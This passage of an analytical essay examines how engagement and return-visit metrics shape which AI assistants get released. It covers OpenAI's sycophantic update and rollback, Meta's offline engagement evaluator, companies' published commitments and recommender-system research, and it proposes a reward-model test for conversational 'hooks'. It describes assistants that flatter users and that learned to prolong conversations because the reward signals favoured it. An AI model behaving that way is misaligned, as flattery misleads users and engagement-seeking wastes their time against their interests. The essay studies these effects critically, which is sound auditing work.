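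Neither account shows that HH was chosen on return rates alone, since users also preferred its answers. The selection did not create the flattery either. According to the reporters, teams that examined HH afterwards concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the A/B test could have caught the fault, and the measures it used seem to have favoured the faulty candidate. With five finalists, for example, the table above gives a shift of 0.58 standard deviations in any trait correlated at 0.5 with the measure used to choose.

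The rollback didn't fully fix the problem either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. The reporters say the company kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. A company can only release a whole model, so it has to accept the traits it dislikes along with the ones it wants.

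In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff in October that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This business target isn't a reward signal, and new sign-ups can raise daily users even if existing users don't visit more often. But a team with that target has a reason to prefer the candidate model that people open every day.

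### Predicting return visits before a live test

Live experiments limit how strongly a company can select among models, because each one takes time and requires users. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (September 2026), Meta researchers described an evaluator that predicts a candidate's effect on engagement before anyone has used it. They built it because their live tests take seven days, and a typical test can compare only a few of the candidates that teams would like to try. The evaluator scores versions of an assistant that uses tools and holds multi-turn conversations, whereas *CharacterFlywheel* was about characters for social chat.

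It works in three stages. Each candidate first writes replies to the same 4,832 conversation openings, taken from real logs. A classifier, trained on logged conversations much as p(continue) was, then scores every reply for the chance that the user will start a new session within six hours of the current one ending. Finally, a formula turns the difference between a candidate's average score and that of the current version into a predicted change in engagement:

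predicted change = d × (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄).

One of the z terms is the difference in classifier scores. Another indicates whether the candidate is in a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability. The factor d adjusts for the length of the live test. Meta fitted the weights β to past A/B test results but doesn't publish the weights or identify the other two z terms, so an outsider can't tell which features of a reply the evaluator favours.

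The researchers checked it against 489 comparisons between a candidate and a control, from 27 live experiments. The strongest evidence comes from the last 113 comparisons, in eight experiments that ran after they had fixed the formula. The evaluator makes a call only when its estimate is clearly above or below zero, and a call is correct if the live test finds a statistically significant change in the same direction. F1 combines false alarms and misses in one number:

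F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + all significant live results).

The evaluator got 58 of its 75 calls right, and 68 of the live results were significant, so its F1 is 116/143, or 81.1%. The classifier's score alone reached 34.3%.

| Comparisons | Number | F1, classifier alone | F1, full evaluator | Calls in the wrong direction, alone / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 / 0 |
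| Between capability tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 / 0 |
| Within one tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 / 0 |

The full evaluator improves on the classifier almost entirely in comparisons between tiers, where the classifier alone nearly always predicted the wrong direction and the tier term corrected it. But Meta uses the evaluator to decide which training checkpoints to test live and which system prompts to promote, and most of those comparisons are within one tier. There the full evaluator did only slightly better than the classifier, and the difference could be chance. It made 42 calls, of which live tests confirmed 25 and left 17 unresolved. That is good enough to be useful when a company has many checkpoints and can run few experiments.

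Even a rough predictor can produce strong selection if it takes little compute to run. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.6 with real return rates, and the unmeasured goodnight habit is related to those scores only through return rates. Picking the best of 100 checkpoints by score then moves the habit by 0.5 × 0.6 × 2.51, or about 0.75 standard deviations. That is almost as much as picking the best of ten with a perfectly accurate live test.

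The test also leaves out many users who left satisfied. The researchers dropped single-turn conversations when they built their set of openings, and gave less weight to those with two or three turns. Someone who asked about limescale, read the answer and closed the app would not appear at all. The researchers also used a language model to find the turns where the next reply could make the most difference, and it rated greetings low. It would probably rate a goodnight low too, so the evaluator may reveal little about how a candidate handles someone who wants to leave.

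"The optimization target is not user welfare," the researchers write, warning that a system tuned towards that target can reward needlessly long interactions. Like p(continue), the six-hour label doesn't separate users whom the assistant helped from those who come back because it didn't help them. The researchers say the evaluator should never serve as a launch criterion, and that decisions rest on live experiments and human review.

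This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the live experiments in the study also measure engagement. A candidate that helps people finish sooner could be rejected at the first stage for its predicted return rate or, if it passed, at the second for its actual one. Only the human reviewers could save it, and they may never see it. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluator could discard a candidate that would have helped users, and that they can't tell from their data how often this happens.

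### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI has been the most explicit about return visits. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, three months after the rollback, says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This is close to the satisfied-exit test. But the post also says that OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

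Return rates can be evidence of whether an assistant helps its users. People can go elsewhere, so an assistant that wastes their time should lose users. Returning also takes more effort than tapping a thumbs-up, and users decide whether to return after they have had a chance to act on the answer. If an update made the assistant invent train times, people who missed their trains would be less likely to return, even if they had liked the answers at first. In Chai's experiment, too, avoiding replies that users rejected raised retention more than aiming for longer conversations did.

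The argument is much stronger for monthly returns than for daily ones. Suppose a user needs an assistant once every ten days on average, at random times, and always leaves satisfied. The chance that they need it again is about 10% within a day, 50% within a week, and 95% within 30 days. About nine in ten such users would therefore count as failures on a daily measure, but only about one in twenty on a monthly one. OpenAI's post doesn't give the weight of each measure. According to the employees, HH did well on daily returns, and the October target was for daily users.

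The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the public document that describes how its models should behave, has a section headed "No other objectives" that bars the assistant from pursuing goals beyond those its instructions entail. Its examples of such goals include revenue and upselling for OpenAI, but not engagement or time spent. In one illustration, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading to a paid plan, and the assistant should tell them that the free plan may be enough.

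In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* described the section more broadly, as a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The scope of that commitment depends on how OpenAI decides which time is non-beneficial. The wording also concerns how the company optimises responses, and someone could argue that choosing between finished models on return rates is a separate matter. A company can release an assistant because users came back to it, even if the assistant has no goal of bringing them back.

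OpenAI says this commitment covers what it intends in training as well as behaviour that anyone can measure directly, so the tests it published alongside the post, which check whether models follow the spec in sample scenarios, can't confirm it. OpenAI has since changed the text. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announces a version organised around five core values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares that version with its predecessor and finds the two similar in philosophy and practice. Whether OpenAI has kept its promise about time on site is best judged against the wording in force when it released the model in question.

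*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its assistant to have, says that Claude should not try to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn to write it. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

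Claude's constitution comes closer to defining welfare than OpenAI's statements do, because its standard depends on why users return. That standard is also harder to check, since logs record visits but not the reasons for them. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training, but that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. They also describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, so Anthropic has a financial reason to care about return visits too. The constitution's passages on engagement cover how Claude should behave, but not how Anthropic chooses between candidate models.

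### Records that would test these statements

Outsiders can't check any of these statements from the released model alone, because they would need to compare it with the candidates that lost. The most useful record would list every candidate that reached a live test, its results on each measure, and the reasons for the final choice. With such a list, OpenAI could run its present sycophancy tests on the candidates that lost to HH. If HH were more sycophantic than all of them, that would suggest the A/B test had selected for flattery. If they were all about equally sycophantic, the sycophancy would have come mainly from training.

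| Statement | Record that would test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: what matters more than time spent is whether users did what they came for | Measures and thresholds for each launch decision | No measure of completed tasks, or return rates outweighing a worse result on it |
| OpenAI: return visits show that ChatGPT is useful | Return rates and delayed surveys for the same versions | Versions that raised returns but not users' later verdicts |
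| OpenAI: no optimising for non-beneficial time on site | All reward signals and their weights, and the working definition of "non-beneficial" | A reward for continued use with no check on benefit |
| Askell and colleagues: Claude should not foster excessive engagement | Annotators' guidelines, reward scores for replies to farewells, and release measures | Higher scores for replies that try to keep a user who wants to go |
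| *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*: the evaluator is never a launch criterion | A log of every candidate scored, including those dropped before a live test | System prompts released on predicted engagement alone |

Regulators can compel companies to produce such records. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. They included OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, but not Anthropic. The commission's questions included how the companies make money from user engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. Those questions are broad enough to cover A/B results, although the announcement didn't specifically mention the choice between candidate models. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without opening an enforcement case, and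 the answers go to its staff, not to the public.

A California law signed in October 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, but it does not require them to disclose return rates.

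## Separating value from engagement in recommender systems

People return to a product both because it helps them and because they feel an urge to, and even complete launch records would not separate these causes, since a return rate combines them. Researchers first met this problem in recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. They have proposed several ways to separate the two causes, and each needs either information from outside the logs or an assumption that the logs can't confirm.

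### Two products with the same return rate

Suppose the chance that a user comes back the next day is

return = 0.10 + 0.4 × benefit + 0.4 × urge.

Benefit is the share of visits that give the user something they value on reflection. Urge is the strength, from 0 to 1, of the pull to open the app regardless of benefit. If a helpful visit is worth 1 to the user and the time spent on any visit is worth 0.5, average welfare per visit is benefit minus 0.5.

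Product A is an assistant that usually helps people and then lets them leave. Product B rarely helps, but it ends each evening's chat on a cliffhanger.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Urge | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Next-day return rate | 46% | 46% |
| Welfare per visit | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Visits that users call worthwhile in a survey | 80% | 10% |
| Return rate after an experiment halves the urge | 44% | 30% |

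The logs provide one equation with two unknowns. Data from a million more users would make the 46% more precise but leave benefit just as uncertain. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict exactly the same data, so more of the same data can't distinguish them.

Either of the last two rows would distinguish A from B. A survey measures benefit directly if people answer honestly and those who answer resemble those who don't. The experiment weakens the urge without changing the benefit, for instance by turning off notifications for a random half of users. Returns then fall by 2 percentage points for A and 16 for B. This assumes that the notifications have no value of their own, which would be wrong for someone who used them as medication reminders. Another behavioural measure, such as session length, helps only if we already know how much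 of it comes from benefit and how much from urge.

### When longer sessions are worth less

A company that only wants its users to be happy can still mistake engagement for value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to maximise its users' utility but can observe only their behaviour. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants a refill, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

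Each user in the model has two selves. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. Every item costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v on average, and after each one the interest continues with probability q. Once the interest has gone, further items are worth nothing. But after any item there is a probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, that system 1 moves on to the next before system 2 can object. The expected session length T and utility S are

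T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

In both formulas the first term covers the part of the session that the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. System 2 decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if S would be negative. With W at 1 and v at 2, the formulas give:

| Design | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
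| Holds real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The second and fourth designs both double the session length, but one doubles the user's utility and the other reduces it to zero. A platform that records only session lengths can't tell which it has built. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility. If moreishness increases further, the user goes "cold turkey" and stops using the platform, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses.

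In this model, if more moreish items are also more enjoyable, utility can rise with engagement before it falls. If no item is very moreish and all are worth about the same, maximising engagement gets close to the best possible utility.

The most engaging content can fail to be the most useful in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. The second way needs no compulsion. Suppose an assistant's messages are worth 3 each and it finishes a job in two messages on average. With W at 1 and no moreishness, the user's utility is 4. A version that spreads the job over ten messages worth 1.3 each gives a utility of 3, so the user is worse off even though the session is five times as long. An auditor who looked only for cliffhangers and pleas to stay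 would miss this loss.

The model also makes the satisfied-exit test precise. Once system 2 is done, each further item adds 1 to session length and lowers utility by W, so an objective based on session length counts leaving at that point as a loss.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several measurements that would distinguish the cases. A platform could survey people after their sessions and check how reported utility changes with session length. Among long enough sessions, reported utility rises if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q. The platform could also ask people how much time they had wanted to spend. In the third row of the table, people wanted 5 items and consumed 9, and an overrun of 4 implies that p is 0.8. The overrun is a poor target, though, because someone who avoids the app altogether has no overrun.

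A platform can test whether engagement reflects value by inserting breaks. People who are still interested will carry on after a break, while those continuing on a system 1 impulse get a chance to leave. If many people leave straight after the break, the content is probably moreish. A chatbot developer could run a similar test by removing the closing questions from a random half of conversations, since users who still needed something would ask for it anyway.

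The platform can also count visitors. People differ in what else they could be doing, so fewer of them visit as utility falls, and longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign that utility has fallen. This inference assumes that system 2 alone decides whether to visit and correctly predicts what the session will be worth. Under those assumptions, OpenAI is partly right to treat return visits as evidence of usefulness, since nobody would return if they expected to be worse off for it. But return visits don't measure how useful a session is, because the same user would open the app for a session worth 10 or a session worth 1. If users open the app out of habit, a return visit doesn't even show that they expected to benefit.

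### Inferring value from return times

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, drop the assumption that the thoughtful self makes every decision to visit. In their model both selves bring people back, and the researchers try to separate them by timing. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. A session that ended s units of time ago adds

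α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

to the rate at which the user starts new ones. Here α₁ is the number of extra visits that the session triggers through impulse, α₂ is the number that it triggers through utility, and β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. The key assumption is that impulse fades faster. In most of the simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time about 2% of the impulsive effect remained and 37% of the other.

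Each α value depends on how well the session's content matched the tastes of one of the user's two selves. The algorithm estimates which content leads to slow-fading returns and recommends more of it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that both sets of tastes can be recovered from enough data if the two speeds of fading differ and some further conditions hold. One condition is that a session's content doesn't depend on when the user visited before, which would be hard to satisfy in a chat that continues yesterday's conversation.

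Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. Recommending by estimated utility reached the highest utility possible in the simulation, while optimising for a blend of both tastes reached roughly half of that when the two conflicted even slightly. When the effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of the user's tastes were badly wrong. The method may also need a lot of data. In the experiment on fading speeds, the algorithm had 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike.

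The mathematics separates a fast-fading effect from a slow-fading one, but only the assumption about impulse identifies the slow one as utility. If the names were swapped, the formula would predict exactly the same visits, so return times can't test the assumption, even with a larger sample.

Habit is an obvious counterexample, because the method assigns high utility to a nightly chat with a companion if each chat strengthens a routine that takes weeks to fade. The same is true of a compulsion that builds slowly. The method makes the opposite error with the kettle answer, which it would rate as nearly worthless because the answer leads to few further visits of any kind.

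Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, and that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated, and expect their method to be a better guide to utility than clicks or watch time. This expectation seems reasonable for clickbait, which disappoints people quickly, but much less convincing for a companion app, where attachment might be the slowest effect to fade.

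*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also models people as using a system more often when the utility of what they consume exceeds a natural rate of decay, but extended consumption reduces their interest. Suggesting a break can therefore sustain engagement in the long run. An auditor can't treat an assistant's advice to go for a walk as proof of a welfare objective, because training for long-term use could produce the same advice.

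### Anchoring value to one trusted signal

Another approach is to pick one behaviour whose meaning seems clear and use it to interpret all the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with the notifications that Twitter's algorithms sent to users' phones. They treat value as a latent variable, something that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from its effects, as psychologists do with intelligence. For each notification, V is 1 if the user valued it and 0 if not, and the aim is to estimate

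P(V = 1 | everything the user did).

"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" uses a behaviour with a known meaning as its anchor. That behaviour is pressing the "See less often" button, which the paper assumes nobody does on a notification they value.

A simplified calculation shows how this helps. Suppose people press the button on 4% of the notifications they don't value and never on the ones they do value. If they press it on only 0.4% of the notifications they reply to, then they didn't value a tenth of those notifications, so a notification that gets a reply has a 90% chance of being one they value.

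An anchor has to meet three conditions:

1. It carries information about value, whatever else the user did.
2. It doesn't influence the other behaviours. A button that people press last usually qualifies.
3. Once someone has pressed it, it means the same thing whatever they did beforehand.

The method also needs a rough estimate of how clicking and opening depend on value. Milli and colleagues got theirs by comparing notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They then fitted the model to three days of data. Before taking a user's behaviour into account, they assumed a 50% chance that the user values a notification.

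| What the user did | Chance they valued it, full model | Same, ignoring that people click before they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked it in the app | 65% | 32% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 69% | 44% |
| Watched the video | 77% | 25% |
| Followed the link | 84% | 32% |
| Replied | 93% | 57% |
| Lingered more than 12 seconds | 95% | 25% |

The learned relationship between time in the app and value also depended on how the visit began. Many active minutes implied a 91% chance of value if the notification had brought the user into the app, but only 64% if they were already there.

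The last column comes from an earlier version of the model. People often have to click on a notification to find out that they don't want it, so they are more likely to press "See less often" on an unwanted notification if they have clicked it. Suppose they press it on 8% of the unwanted notifications they click, instead of 4%, and that 35% of the notifications they click are unwanted. They will then press it on 2.8% of all the notifications they click. An analyst who still assumed 4% would wrongly conclude that 70% of those notifications were unwanted, and that a click is a sign that someone doesn't want the notification.

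Milli and colleagues corrected this after noticing that most behaviours seemed to lower the chance of value. The correction makes sense, but the same data and anchor had supported opposite conclusions about a click, and the researchers chose between them partly by what they expected to find. They describe agreement with expectations as only one of five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. Another is whether the inferred values predict survey answers, which they leave for later work. They deliberately report no engagement figures, because engagement can't validate a measure that is supposed to differ from it.

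Choosing the anchor is difficult. A "favorite" is not always a sign of value, because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation, much as Meta AI's users sent hearts when signing off. The 93% for replies is also suspicious, because Milli and colleagues themselves mention angry replies as engagement without value. If angry people reply and rarely press the button, the model will treat their replies as signs of value.

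AI assistants have no obvious anchor. "That's not what I asked" is clearly negative, but it prompts another answer and so changes what the user does next, which breaks the second condition. Deleting a conversation comes last, but people also do it for privacy. Someone acting compulsively may never press any button while the compulsion lasts, so the first condition fails for the users who matter most. Asking people a week later which conversations they would rather not have had would be closer to an anchor, but it would produce far fewer labels.

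### What users say about their feeds

A more direct approach is to ask people about each item. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

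Readers rated tweets from the engagement-ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a tweet from the engagement-ranked feed would be rated higher than one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For political tweets, ratings were 0.18 standard deviations lower in the engagement-ranked feed. Its tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

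People reported feeling happier when reading the engagement feed, by 0.12 standard deviations, but their anger rose by 0.27, and sadness and anxiety rose too. The researchers had expected more happiness and less anger, anxiety and sadness, because platforms choose their rankings by testing retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. The results show that the retention tests had not selected simply for rankings that put people in a good mood.

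Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they said they most wanted. It contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Training an assistant on stated preferences could similarly make it more likely to agree with its users.

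The audit covers a single moment, and the third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and answering so many questions may have tired them. They also made snap judgements about whether they wanted to see more tweets like the one shown, and might have answered differently a week later.

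*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an approach that needs fewer answers from users. A person's answers to a survey about their values set the weights for ranking tweets from their own feed, and the person then compares the result side by side with Twitter's engagement ranking. In a separate experiment, 141 participants saw pairs of feeds and tried to tell which one had been ranked according to a given value. A few survey answers can be used to rank every tweet, but people may describe the values they would like to have rather than the ones they do have.

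### Surveys, quality ratings and user controls in practice

A platform that collects several signals has to decide how much weight to give each one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes setting these weights with the anchor method or by automatically searching for the weights that maximise a chosen metric. It also raises the question of whether a product with more items viewed, less time spent and lower reported satisfaction is better than one with the opposite results. An automated search can't answer that, because somebody has to choose the metric first. Tools exist for asking people how they would make such trade-offs, but few working recommenders use them.

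*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises practitioners' knowledge, drawing on public evidence and a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and elsewhere. It distinguishes four places where a company can "maximise" something: the ranking formula, the tests that decide a launch, comparisons over 6 to 12 months with users who didn't get the new features, and company-wide goals. A company can therefore leave retention out of the formula and still use it to decide launches, and the same is true for AI assistants.

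Ranking by predicted engagement clearly increases use. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In 2020 trials of largely chronological feeds, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These effects on behaviour are large compared with the preference of 0.06 standard deviations in the Twitter audit, although the measures aren't directly comparable.

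Rewarding quality can increase retention further, but the gain takes time to appear. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. The usual launch test of one or two weeks would have missed both reversals. Meta's seven-day tests of its AI characters might miss similar effects.

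These results support using long-run retention rather than short-run engagement as a proxy. They don't show that quality ratings measure welfare, because the outcome in both experiments was how much people used the product.

Surveys about individual items get closer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them, typically to train a model that predicts how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Picking the item with the best predicted answer out of ten would then raise the average real answer by 0.2 × 1.54, or about 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 if the platform knew the real answers. That gain is useful, but the chosen item could easily be one that only resembles the items people praise.

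A small group of heavy users produces most clicks, whereas platforms can show surveys to a random sample of users. But survey results can still be skewed because people choose whether to answer. Suppose 80% of a product's users are satisfied, and 5% of satisfied users answer compared with 20% of dissatisfied ones. Only half of the answers will then be favourable.

Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use user controls, such as buttons to mute a topic or see less of something, but that the choices of those who do agree well with quality ratings and surveys.

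People try to game any signal that affects a ranking. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages aimed at American identity groups. They mainly reposted content that had already done well. Training an assistant can exploit a signal without outside manipulation, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, as it did when Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye.

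| Proxy | Main weakness | How it could mislead the developer of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Survey after a conversation | Non-response | The kettle user has gone before the question appears |
| Model that predicts survey answers | Sparse labels | It learns that polite replies score well and misses rare harms |
| Stated preferences | Self-report bias | People ask for honest criticism because it sounds sensible, then dislike getting it |
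| Quality ratings | Gaming | Training produces the features that raters look for without the substance |
| Buttons for negative feedback | Few users press them | Confident or annoyed users speak for everyone else |

The proxies have different weaknesses, so combining them helps. A change that raises return visits but lowers delayed survey scores deserves a closer look, even if neither measure is reliable alone.

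### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Recent industry work has moved from optimising for immediate clicks to optimising for longer-term behaviour, but often without measuring whether users benefit. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest chooses "downstream rewards", which credit a recommendation for what the user does later in the session.

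The team tested about a thousand signals to see which predicted that people would return. It looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and checked which behaviours preceded a rise to at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of people made that jump. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted it well, whereas clicking briefly on many topics predicted a lower chance of it after adjusting for how much people had seen.

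Wang and colleagues report that deeper actions go with longer sessions, longer sessions with faster return, and faster return with retention. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner than those with shorter ones. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. For example, someone planning a wedding will save more pictures, stay longer and return sooner whatever Pinterest recommends.

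The main reward adds up the valued actions that follow a recommendation, with a discount for later ones:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose each save gives the system a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. One person finds the right kitchen design, saves it and leaves, so the system receives 1. Another person finds and saves the same design, then saves three more pictures that they will never look at again, so the system receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.44. The system met both people's needs equally well, so this reward fails the satisfied-exit test.

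A second reward penalises recommendations that people open and abandon almost immediately. The first version used a one-second threshold for everyone and improved overall results on the home feed, but longer measurement showed that retention fell among less frequent users. With a half-second threshold for that group, "successful sessions" rose by 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%. People also hid and reported fewer items, which is some evidence that they liked the recommendations better.

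Pinterest judged the rewards by time spent, numbers of active users and successful sessions, which are those where the user performs at least one action from a list that includes saving, searching and clicking. It reports no survey of satisfaction or wellbeing. Its closest measure of task completion is the share of searches that led to a significant action such as a click or save, which rose 0.25%. That measure still counts good abandonment, where users find what they need without taking such an action, as failure.

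Wang and colleagues say openly that they optimise engagement and retention, but they also describe their rewards as approximating "long-term user value", which a reader could easily take to mean benefit to the user. Milli, Belli and Hardt would object that Wang's team chose its proxies because they predicted that users would return, then tested them largely on whether users returned and how much they used the platform. An AI developer could follow the same procedure with chat logs and sincerely report that it was optimising for more than engagement.

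### Changing a ranking and measuring wellbeing

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the missing measurement is feasible. The researchers changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that either left their feeds alone or applied one of five alternative rankings. Some promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and one added news from credible sources. The researchers surveyed participants at the start, before the election and before the inauguration.

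| Outcome, all five rankings together | Change compared with the ordinary feeds |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Hostility between party supporters | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Reported experiences on the platforms | Slightly worse |
| Wellbeing | No detectable effect |

No single measure of the rankings' effects could have substituted for the others. The rankings would have seemed to improve X and make Facebook and Reddit worse if judged by time spent. The wellbeing survey detected no change, people reported slightly worse experiences, and political hostility fell a little.

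The wellbeing result is weak evidence that ranking has no effect on it. Four of the five rankings aimed to reduce polarization and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news, so none directly aimed to make people feel better. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Survey responses also fell from 16,823 at the start to 3,739 at the end. If those last respondents were split between the groups in the same proportions as the whole sample, a simple comparison of their answers would reliably detect a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues could detect smaller differences because they took account of people's earlier answers, but they could still have missed a small effect.

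Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that ranking changes seldom shift wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would still matter across hundreds of millions of people. Detecting it would take about 17,000 completed surveys per version, compared with 1,570 for a shift of 0.1, but a large platform could collect that many.

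## Inspecting a reward model

An auditor with access to a reward model can check in an afternoon whether it gives lower scores to replies that let the user end the conversation. The auditor writes pairs of replies that answer the same message equally well, with only one reply in each pair letting the conversation end, then scores them with the reward model and averages the difference. This requires no users, surveys or retraining.

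### The matched-response test

The kettle answer is complete once it has told the user to rinse twice. The auditor can then add different endings to it.

| Ending | Example |
|---|---|
| Clean close | "That should clear it." |
| Idle question | "What other appliances do you have at home?" |
| Appeal to stay | "Don't rush off, I'm enjoying this." |
| Withheld detail | "There's a funny story about vinegar. Want to hear it?" |
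| Neutral addition | "Most supermarkets sell white vinegar in large bottles." |

The idle question, the appeal and the withheld detail are hooks, endings that invite another message when the user needs nothing more. The withheld detail has to be trivial, because a reply that held back a step that protects the kettle would be a worse answer and might score lower for that reason.

For each conversation, the auditor computes

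d = r(answer with hook) − r(answer with clean close),

then takes the average of d. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of conversations.

In an invented example, 200 conversations give an average difference of 0.4 with a standard deviation s of 1.0. The standard error is about 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.54. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.4 means the hook is preferred about 60% of the time, and the interval's ends correspond to 56% and 63%. Detecting an average difference of only 0.1 with 80% power would take about 785 conversations.

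Training can amplify a preference as mild as 60%. RLHF commonly maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, a reward advantage of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a reply by e^(0.4/β). If β is 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 55, so an assistant that used hooks in 20% of its replies before training would use them in 93% at the optimum, though real training usually stops short of that point.

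A difference of 0.4 is hard to interpret without the reward model's scale. The *reward-lens* paper (Nadaf, 2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, compares two public models on pairs of better and worse replies. On helpfulness, the average gap in score was 6.4 points for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. A hook that adds 0.4 points would therefore be minor in Skywork but five times the usual gap in ArmoRM. Converting scores to percentages is also misleading for ArmoRM, because a typical gap would become a 52% preference, although the model picked the better reply in 94% of a set of diagnostic pairs. An auditor should therefore also report the difference as a share of the model's usual gap between good and bad replies.

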